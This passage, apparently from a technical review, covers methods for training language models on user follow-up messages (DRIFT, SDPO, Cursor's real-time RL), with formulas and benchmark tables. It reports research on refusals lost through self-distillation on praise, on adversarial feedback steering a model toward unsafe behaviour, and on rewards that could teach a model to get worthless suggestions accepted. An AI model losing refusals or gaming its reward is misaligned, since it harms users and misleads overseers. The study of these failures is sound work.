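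Another test used 540 held-out WildChat requests that had led to complaints. GPT-4 judged the responses with and without a checklist summarising what each user wanted, because it tends to judge by its own preferences. Without the checklist, LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of cases and lost in 38.8%, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten. With the checklist, it won in 50.8% of cases.

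Judging an answer by what the user asked for is sensible. With a checklist, GPT-4's judgments agreed with human ones 57% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. But GPT-4 wrote the checklists in the same way that it wrote down the user wishes behind the training data. If it systematically misreads a certain kind of complaint, the model learns the misreading and scores higher on the test for it.

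### Why DRIFT trains on complaints

Satisfied users have little reason to say so, whereas dissatisfied users have to write again if they still want a good answer. In the 88,920 conversations that Wang and colleagues used for DRIFT, users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. Praise may also be a less reliable signal than complaints. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Refusals explained few complaints, since they made up less than 3% of the answers in every group.

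DRIFT also has a mathematical motivation. Let $s$ stand for the bracket in the DPO loss, which measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer $y_w$ and away from the rejected answer $y_l$. The gradient for one pair is then

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-s)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-s)$ is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. At $s = 4$ it is 0.018, and the pair has almost no further effect. The bracket can also make the update small when the two answers are very similar, because raising one while lowering the other changes little.

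The second problem affects SPIN, which uses satisfactory answers from the log as preferred and the policy's own answers as rejected. Once the policy has learned to write like the satisfactory answers, both answers in a pair come from the same distribution. Any two answers are then equally likely to be paired in either order, so the updates largely cancel. Methods that draw both answers from the current policy face a similar risk. DRIFT's rejected answers came from ChatGPT and never change, so they should remain different from what the policy writes.

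The researchers prove that if $\sigma(-s)$ is at least $\tau$ for a share $p_0$ of the pairs, and the bracket has an average size of at least $\Delta$ in those pairs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L\| \;\ge\; \beta\,\tau\,p_0\,\Delta.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.3$ and $p_0 = 0.5$, the average gradient is at least $0.015\,\Delta$. The proof assumes that enough pairs remain unlearned, which may fail because the policy trains on the same rejected answers in every round and could learn to avoid them. The result also differs from the one for SPIN, since it bounds the average size of the updates from individual pairs, while the SPIN result bounds the size of the average update. Two opposite updates of size 1 have an average size of 1, but their average is zero. The theory makes DRIFT's advantage plausible, but the experiments have to establish it.

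### What DRIFT achieved

Training began with 491 conversations in which a user complained about one answer and was satisfied with the revision. These conversations provide the only pairs in either dataset for which the same user reacted to both answers. Training continued with two rounds of DRIFT on about 11,000 complaints. The researchers also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores determined which answers to reject. WildBench, the first benchmark in the table, consists of difficult requests from real users.

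| Qwen2.5 model | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 wins | Wins corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| 7B, after the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| 7B, DRIFT on complaints | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| 7B, DRIFT on UltraFeedback | 50.3 | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| 14B, original | 55.1 | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| 14B, after the 491 pairs | 54.9 | 40.3% | 45.8% |
| 14B, DRIFT on complaints | 58.3 | 45.3% | 44.9% |
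| 14B, DRIFT on UltraFeedback | 59.3 | 48.9% | 47.4% |

DRIFT outperformed the other methods and stayed stable for longer. With the 7B model, SPIN's WildBench score fell to 37.9 after two rounds, and the score of a method that drew both answers in each pair from the policy fell to 46.2. DRIFT scored 52.5 in the fourth round and 51.2 in the fifth.

The gain over the original model is harder to interpret. On WildBench, the 7B model's answers became 10% longer and the 14B model's 22% longer, and correcting for length removes most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2. The 7B model had already made most of its remaining gain after training on the 491 pairs, and the 14B model did slightly worse after DRIFT than before. The largest gains in the paper's abstract, 7.61% on WildBench and 12.29% on AlpacaEval 2, come from the 14B model with UltraFeedback, so this model benefited from DRIFT even without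 real complaints.

Another experiment suggests that the content of the complaints hardly mattered. When the 7B model wrote its preferred answers from only the original request, without the complaint or the instruction to improve, it still scored 51.0 on WildBench and won 45.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that the gains come from how DRIFT pairs answers. The result also means that users contributed mainly by marking which logged answers to reject.

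Even that contribution is uncertain, because the researchers didn't try rejecting random logged answers. WildChat's answers came from 2023 versions of GPT, and newer small models often write better ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 30.0 on WildBench, far below the original 7B model, so rejecting almost any of its answers in favour of a fresh one might help. Liu and colleagues' results on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of chats with older open models, hint at this. A reward model scored a new GPT-4o-mini answer above the logged one in 86% of cases where the user had complained, and in 88% of randomly chosen cases. By that measure, the answers that drew complaints were no worse than the rest, although the reward model had no access to what the users had wanted.

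### Scoring answers by imagined replies

Developers can also dispense with real follow-up messages and ask a language model how a user would probably react. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024), the researchers wrote ten positive and ten negative replies for each of three qualities (understanding, engagingness and instruction-following), such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" For each quality, the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

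$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f\in F^+}\log p(f\mid x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f\in F^-}\log p(f\mid x,y),$$

where $F^+$ and $F^-$ are the positive and negative replies and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a reply as the next message. The reward is the average over the three qualities. If the model gives the positive reply a log-probability of −8 after clear stain-removal steps and the negative one −11, the steps score 3. With −10 and −9, a vague paragraph scores −1. The subtraction matters because some conversations make any short reply more probable. With LLaMA 3 8B, this score picked the answer that people or GPT-4 had preferred 66.4% of the time, but only 54.7% with the positive replies alone. The researchers then used the score to choose DPO pairs from the model's own answers, which raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.7% to 33.2%. The same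 procedure lowered Qwen2 7B's from 29.7% to 28.8%. A conventional reward model trained on about a million comparisons took LLaMA 3 to 41.4%. No user takes part in any of this, so the method captures only what the scoring model already expects of users.

### When feedback helped and when it hurt

The idea that ordinary chats contain useful training data had support before WildFeedback. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from chat logs, trained models on them and reported improvements. According to Wang and colleagues, they found feedback in about 30% of conversations. Chuanyang Jin and colleagues at Meta also trained models on such feedback in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025).

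Liu and colleagues got less favourable results. They first followed the 2024 approach, which makes praised answers more probable and criticised ones less probable without forming pairs. With WildChat data, this raised Mistral-7B's WildBench score from −19.0 to 11.7 but lowered Vicuna-7B's from 26.0 to 24.3. With LMSYS data, Mistral barely improved and Vicuna fell to 21.3.

They then tested whether the content of a complaint helps, using the comparison missing from WildFeedback. GPT-4o-mini answered requests that had drawn complaints, either from the request alone or with the old answer and the complaint in view. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 20,000 new answers of each kind, and on new answers to random requests. These are the scores for WildChat data:

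| Fine-tuning data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, but hurt on WildBench, where requests are longer and more detailed. With LMSYS data, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Choosing requests that had drawn complaints worked no better on WildBench than choosing requests at random.

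Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. In the stain example, the user mentions the kitchen only in the second message, but the model learns to give the kitchen recipe in response to the first. From thousands of such pairs, it could learn to add restrictions and details that nobody has requested yet. This can improve the answer to a short, vague question, but a user who has already specified everything gets additions they didn't want. WildFeedback's preferred answers carry the same risk, and WildFeedback looked for widely shared wishes only when selecting its test set.

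Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to detect its benefit. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in coding and mathematics, and had a model insert four kinds of error, such as replacing one software library with another. A second model then revised each faulty answer with or without a simulated user's comment. Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors without a comment and 81% with one that explained the correction. In a smaller test, it fixed 66% when the comment only identified the problem and 60% when it was told only that something was wrong, so most of the benefit came from the comment's content. Of 1,000 complaints from real users, Qwen3-8B resolved 26% without seeing the complaint and 53% with it, while the stronger Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% and 89%.

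The researchers selected the real cases in which only the revision that used the complaint had solved the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which revision was better. It chose the successful one in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. Revisions that used the feedback contained more corrections of content, while those without it contained more changes of style, and the judge seemed to favour the style changes. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 often preferred the ordinary answer until they gave it a checklist of the user's wishes.

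This is a good reason to distrust AI judges that cannot see the complaint, but the evidence from real users is weaker than the evidence from inserted errors. Another AI judge decided whether a revision had solved the problem. Its agreement with a human annotator, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. The judge also checked each revision against the complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint.

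The reply also doesn't explain the training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions but trained no model. GPT-4 judged both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so a general failure by GPT-4 to recognize useful feedback can't easily explain a gain on one and a loss on the other. As in the vegan pasta example, a complaint that helps fix one answer may not suit the next person who asks the same question. Later methods drop the constructed pair and train directly on the follow-up message, but they face the same problem.

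## Learning from the next message by self-distillation

A chatbot can often fix an answer after a user complains, but it tends to repeat the mistake in the next conversation. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues at ETH Zurich, MIT and the University of Zurich propose a way to make the correction last. They train the model to start with the answer it would have given if it had already seen the user's next message. The method needs no rewritten answers, reward model or classifier to find complaints.

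Distillation usually means training a student model to imitate the output probabilities of a stronger teacher. Here one model serves as both, and the teacher's only advantage is that its prompt contains the follow-up message. The researchers call the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), after an earlier method that several of them helped develop.

### Scoring an answer in hindsight

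Each training example consists of the conversation $x$ up to and including the user's request, the answer $y$ that the model wrote from $x$ alone, and the user's follow-up message $o$. The researchers build a second prompt that repeats $x$ and adds a block labelled as hindsight context. The block opens with "The following is a future user message", then gives an instruction to let that message guide the answer to the original request, and ends with the message itself. The model computes how probable each token of $y$ is under this new prompt, which takes a single pass through the network because the model doesn't write a new answer.

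The comparison gives every token $y_i$ its own advantage,

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. If the follow-up makes the token more probable, the advantage is positive and training reinforces the token. If the follow-up makes it less probable, training suppresses it.

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." If the comma after YES had probability 0.20 when the model wrote it and has probability 0.05 in hindsight, its advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.20) \approx -1.39$, so training makes the comma less likely there. If YES itself rises from 0.60 to 0.75, its advantage is 0.22, and training makes it more likely. A DPO pair with this answer as the rejected response would lower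 the probability of the whole answer, including the correct YES.

The same procedure can also be written as a distillation loss:

$$L = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big).$$

The bar means that the teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each update. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore complaints. Suppose that after YES the model can only write a comma or stop, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 originally and 0.05 and 0.95 in hindsight. The advantages are −1.39 and 0.17, and the KL divergence is $0.20 \times 1.39 - 0.80 \times 0.17 \approx 0.14$. This is the average advantage with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means a higher average advantage. The gradient has the form of an ordinary policy gradient:

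$$\nabla L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_i A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big].$$

The researchers use this second form and estimate the average from the one token that appears at each position. This is simpler but noisier than comparing the whole vocabulary.

WildFeedback and DRIFT need GPT-4 to separate feedback from other messages. SDPO has no such step, because a follow-up unrelated to the answer should barely change the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Heatmaps of advantages for 24 interactions show examples of this. After a request to rewrite an email in a formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative advantages. When the user moved on to "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. Unrelated messages sometimes produced weakly positive advantages, mostly on tokens that the model had been unsure about. These illustrative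 examples don't show how often the model misreads a follow-up in real logs.

The email example also shows a weakness. As with the vegan pasta, one user's request changes the answers others receive. People who like an informal draft have little reason to say so and often move on, in which case the advantages from their messages are near zero and do little to offset those from users who asked for formality. A minority could therefore make the model more formal for everyone until others begin to complain.

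### The link to a hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that SDPO implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward, which RLHF has to estimate from labels. Their proposition concerns the advantage of a whole answer, averaged over the replies it might receive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the user's hidden reward for the answer, and $Z$ is a normalising term. The proof rests on two assumptions, which the researchers themselves describe as clearly idealised:

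1. Users choose their replies according to the reward these bring. The probability of reply $o$ after answer $y$ is proportional to $p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}$, where $p(o\mid x)$ is how common the reply is in general. The hidden reward $r(x,y)$ is the average of $r(x,y,o)$ over the replies that the user sends.
2. The model applies Bayes' rule to the follow-up, so that $\pi(y\mid x,o)$ is proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y)$.

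Unlike the term that cancels in DPO, $Z(x,y)$ depends on the answer as well as the prompt, because it is the average of $e^{r(x,y,o)}$ over replies in general. If every possible reply to the clear stain-removal steps became 10 points more rewarding, $r(x,y)$ and $\log Z(x,y)$ would both rise by 10, and the advantage would stay the same. The user's overall satisfaction with an answer therefore cancels out, although alignment is supposed to increase it.

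Under the two assumptions, the average advantage measures how unusual the replies to an answer are. It equals the KL divergence between those replies and the replies to the model's answers in general, so it is never negative, even for a terrible answer. Suppose the model gives clear steps 80% of the time and a vague paragraph 20% of the time. Users thank it for the steps 90% of the time and for the paragraph 10% of the time, and otherwise complain. Thanks then make up 74% of all replies. Because complaints are rarer, the paragraph has an average advantage of 0.92 and the steps only 0.08. A method that followed the theory exactly would therefore favour the paragraph.

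SDPO avoids this because real models violate the second assumption. By Bayes' rule, "I said YES or NO only" is strong evidence that the answer was long. If 20% of answers are long, and users make this complaint after half of the long answers and 1% of the short ones, the complaint raises the probability of a long answer from 0.20 to 0.93. The log-ratio would then be +1.53, and training would encourage long answers. In the researchers' example the log-ratio is negative, because the prompt instructs the model to write a good answer in light of the message rather than to guess which answer provoked it. SDPO's success with complaints depends on how well the model follows that instruction, and the proposition doesn't explain that success.

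*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) and *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) later reached a similar result for self-distillation in general. Both show that the token advantages add up to the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the extra context, which measures how much more predictable the context becomes once the answer is known. Making the context more predictable is probably a good sign when the context is the correct solution to a maths problem, but not when it is a complaint. The first paper also found that the signal was nearly uniform across an answer and rewarded generic tokens along with those specific to the problem.

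### Training on logged conversations

For their main experiment, the researchers used the real conversations behind WildFeedback, but not the preferred answers GPT-4 had written for that dataset. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations contained no follow-up. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions, each with at most the last five messages as context. The researchers trained four models on this data: two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Olmo3-7B, one from after supervised fine-tuning and one from after DPO.

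GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged answers, so the data were off-policy. An exact correction would need the probabilities that those models gave to their own tokens, which the logs don't include. The researchers therefore applied the loss directly to the logged answers, and they acknowledge that this introduces a bias. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which also trains on logged interactions, has the same problem and makes a similar compromise, but adds an anchor to the model's earlier behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that their one-token estimate is still unbiased for the modified loss. This is true if the training code samples a new token from the current model at each position, but not if it uses the logged token, which a GPT model chose.

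The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The hard prompts in ArenaHard-v2 are mostly about maths and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
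| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT, WildFeedback | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the changes are improvements, but most are small, and the paper gives no error margins for these benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points means it followed the instructions in about six more of them. The only large gain is Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because the researchers compared four learning rates on this model before using the best one for all the others, and they don't say which data they used to choose it.

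The paper concludes that SDPO works best when the original model can interpret follow-ups reliably, and that smaller models get a weaker signal. The conclusion about smaller models fits Qwen3-4B's lower score on hard prompts, but not its result on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it gained three times as much as Qwen3-8B.

The third row of the table shows results for a random WildChat sample of the same size, not filtered for feedback. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval, though by only about half as much, and got slightly worse on hard prompts. The method evidently tolerates uninformative messages. But filtering for feedback helped, and GPT-4 did the filtering, so the better results in the table still relied on an AI judge.

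To check whether SDPO's gains came simply from imitating ChatGPT, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the logged answers themselves. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an answer, whereas SDPO can also lower it. The fine-tuned model got worse on every benchmark, with its AlpacaEval score falling from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. This drop is unsurprising, since many of the answers came from an older, weaker model and users had complained in more than half of the conversations. It still rules out imitation as the explanation for SDPO's gains.

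The SDPO paper doesn't show that the gains come from what users wrote. The researchers could have tested this by training a model on follow-ups from unrelated conversations, or on the same short message every time. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) ran an experiment close to the second option in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They replaced the feedback with a fixed cue, and with "I like Owls" the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-14B complied with rose from 31% to 73%. They trained repeatedly on 20 harmful requests, so the effect on ordinary chats may be much smaller. Still, a message without any information about the answer can change a model considerably, so SDPO's gains may come partly from the hindsight prompt itself. The SDPO paper also doesn't compare SDPO with DPO on WildFeedback's pairs, which come from the same conversations.

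### Adapting to one simulated user

SDPO can also update a model while one person is using it, so that the model adapts to that person's taste. The researchers tested this only with simulated users. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B summarised posts from the TL;DR dataset for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. Qwen3-8B simulated the user and wrote a short reply to each summary. It also judged the trained model's summaries against the original model's on 256 new prompts, with each pair presented in both orders.

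The trained model won more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, which is only about three updates of 16 interactions each, and more than 95% after 200. It matched, and sometimes beat, the original model with the user's full profile in its prompt.

In the next experiment, the user's preference flipped from concise and casual to detailed and professional after 250 interactions. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. In the last experiment, Qwen3-8B went through 1,500 interactions on a broader set of requests, and the researchers introduced a new preference every 500 interactions: no emojis, no filler praise, and direct answers with little formatting. The model learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones.

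These results show that SDPO can learn a clear preference quickly, but the simulation made this easier than it would be with real people. The simulated users always replied and were instructed to comment only on the preferences in their profile. Real users expressed dissatisfaction in only 12% of the WildChat conversations used for DRIFT. Fifty simulated interactions may therefore contain as much feedback as several hundred real ones.

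The judge received the same profile as the simulated user and was told to ignore factual correctness, so a friendly two-line summary with the facts wrong would beat an accurate one in a formal style. When the same model played both user and judge, it also judged the answers by its own interpretation of "casual", which the trained model had just learned from the replies it wrote as the user. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were too unreliable as users and judges in the experiment with three preferences, so the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

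The three preferences were also unusually compatible. A short answer in plain text that starts with the point has few emojis and little room for praise, so learning the last preference also helps the model learn the other two. Learning that someone wants formal emails but casual explanations would be harder, because the model must also learn when each preference applies. The quick reversal after the flip also has a drawback. If a few dozen messages can undo an established preference, a user in a hurry one afternoon might lose the detailed answers they normally like.

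### Replications and criticism

No independent group seems to have repeated the training on WildChat, but the personalisation results have some outside support. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used distillation from the user's next message as a baseline for its own method. With simulated users who had preferences about writing style, the baseline beat the original model in 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons, averaged over the first 250 interactions. The trained models were two sizes of Qwen3.5 and one of Gemma 4, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was the judge. When the signal was the user's choice of flight from a list instead of a written reply, the baseline raised the accuracy of predicted choices from about 41% to between 62% and 74%.

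However, the baseline's win rate declined in later interactions in some runs, even with more room for the conversation history. Hwang and colleagues suspect that a model trained on raw histories doesn't separate lasting preferences from the needs of a single task. Their method keeps a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises it as evidence accumulates. Both student and teacher see the list. The best version beat the baseline in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.5 points. Users can also read the list to check what the system has inferred, which is hard to do with changed weights.

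Most other criticism concerns self-distillation for reasoning tasks, where the teacher typically sees a correct solution. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that SDPO generalised worse than GRPO and deteriorated when the training data changed between stages. A deployed chatbot would face such changes constantly, although maths problems differ a lot from chats. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), the score of a Qwen3-8B base model, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, fell to zero within 20 training steps. This supports the view that the method needs a model that can already use feedback. Other studies, which *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) surveys, report that information available only to the teacher leaks into what the student learns. In chat, the same leak would lead a model to give the kitchen recipe from the stain example to people who never asked for it.

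The quality of the feedback also matters. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared a teacher that saw the correct solution with one that saw a critique of each step in the student's reasoning. The critique led to a score 5.27 points higher, because it affected only the tokens where the reasoning had failed. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that raw feedback from the environment wasn't enough, and had the teacher first work out what had caused the failure. Users rarely write step-by-step critiques. A message such as "that's wrong" leaves the teacher to find the error, and if it can't, the advantages may penalise the wrong tokens.

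### Harmless feedback and lost refusals

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, so someone could steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over many interactions. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the hindsight prompt, but don't report testing this.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training a model on praise for its safe responses can make it more likely to comply with unsafe requests. In a set-up similar to the personalisation experiments, Qwen3-14B received 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. A simulated user, instructed to accept refusals, praised these responses. After self-distillation on this praise, the model complied with up to 55% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, compared with 31% before. The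 rate reached 64% in a variant that trained the model on answers it had written with the user's comments in its prompt.

The researchers tentatively suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, and that any extra text in the teacher's prompt slightly shifts those tokens' probabilities. Each updated model becomes the next teacher, so the shifts accumulate. As a control, the researchers used an explicit instruction not to help, which pushed the probabilities towards refusal and did not make the models less safe.

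The figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers reported the stage of training at which the model behaved most harmfully on a validation set. In preliminary tests, randomly generated harmless requests didn't cause the problem, but harmless requests that an algorithm had selected for the purpose did. The results therefore don't show that training on WildChat weakened any model's refusals. However, the benchmarks in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* would probably have missed such a weakening, because they cover helpfulness, instructions, reasoning and knowledge, and none measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

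A related method changes both of these suspected causes. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, skip the update whenever the user or a critic is already satisfied with the response, so praise for a refusal would not change the model. They also keep the original model as the teacher throughout, which prevents shifts from building up from one teacher to the next. They introduced these measures to improve personalisation and tested them with simulated students and AI critics, so it is not yet known whether the measures would also preserve refusals. A drawback of the fixed teacher is that the model can no longer use what it has learned to interpret later feedback.

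## Training a deployed assistant while people use it

A company that retrains an assistant on its customers' reactions has to keep the product running while it does so and decide when each new version is fit to release. The makers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, have published unusually detailed accounts of how they do this. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

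### When a code suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next action, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain that wrong suggestions distract people, so the model must also learn when to show nothing.

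A separate filter can do this. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they trained it with reinforcement learning. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

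$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model scores higher by not showing the second. A developer can set any other threshold $t$ by giving a reward of $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection. The choice depends on how much an interruption matters. At a threshold of 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones, and at 15% it makes up for between five and six.

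Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the option of jumping to another place in the code to suggest more. If it ignored size, a closing bracket that people accept 95% of the time would earn 0.70, while a ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time would earn only 0.15. The model could also multiply its reward by splitting the function into ten one-line suggestions.

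The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Nearly all the improvement could therefore come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but these figures don't show that the suggestions themselves got better.

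### Why the data must be fresh

Cursor updates the Tab model with a policy gradient,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action and $R$ is the reward. The formula holds only if the actions come from the policy in training, and a small example shows how badly old data can mislead. Suppose the model can make suggestion A, which users accept 55% of the time, or suggestion B, which they accept 35% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.30 and 0.10. If the model currently makes each suggestion half the time, the gradient for A's logit (the number that the model converts into A's probability) is

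$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05.$$

This is positive, so training makes A more likely. Now suppose the logs come from an older version that suggested A only 10% of the time. The same calculation gives

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.30 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 = -0.03,$$

and training makes A less likely, although users prefer it. B has collected more reward in total only because the older version suggested it more often.

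Developers can correct for this by weighting each logged suggestion by its new probability divided by its old one. But suggestions the old model rarely made get very large weights, as rare copies do under inverse propensity scoring. Cursor instead releases the updated model and collects users' reactions to it. In September 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each cycle covers 25 to 33 million requests, although the model shows no suggestion for some of them.

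Other developers use parts of this approach. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub describes using rewards and penalties to teach Copilot's completion model what makes a suggestion useful. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop. The developer trains the model on users' acceptances and rejections, then releases the updated model if its acceptance rate is higher than the original's. This test can detect a failed update but not a model that has learned to get worthless suggestions accepted, because the test and the reward both measure acceptance.

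### A new version of the agent every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands to complete a task. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, posted in March 2026, argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. They therefore also train Composer on the reactions of real users, in a loop with five steps:

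1. The editor records how people respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor's data systems convert these records into rewards.
3. The training system updates all the model's weights.
4. The engineers run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, they release the new version, and users' reactions to it start the next cycle.

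The whole loop takes about five hours, so the data come entirely or almost entirely from the version in training. The signal is still noisy enough that the engineers need large batches to make progress. The tests in step 4 can catch a loss of coding ability but are less likely to catch a change in manner. *Introducing Composer 2.5* acknowledges that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style well, or whether the agent puts the right amount of effort into a task, and that both matter in practice.

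Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. With real-time training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no base rates, sample sizes or error margins. If 10% of conversations originally contained a dissatisfied message, a relative drop of 3.13% would lower the share to about 9.7%. Each group would need more than 70,000 independent conversations for a difference this small to reach twice its standard error. Cursor probably has that many, but outsiders can't check.

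The fall in latency also makes the other two figures harder to interpret. At compar:IA, the way responses were delivered was enough to change visitors' ratings, so some of Composer's users may have complained less only because the agent was faster.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

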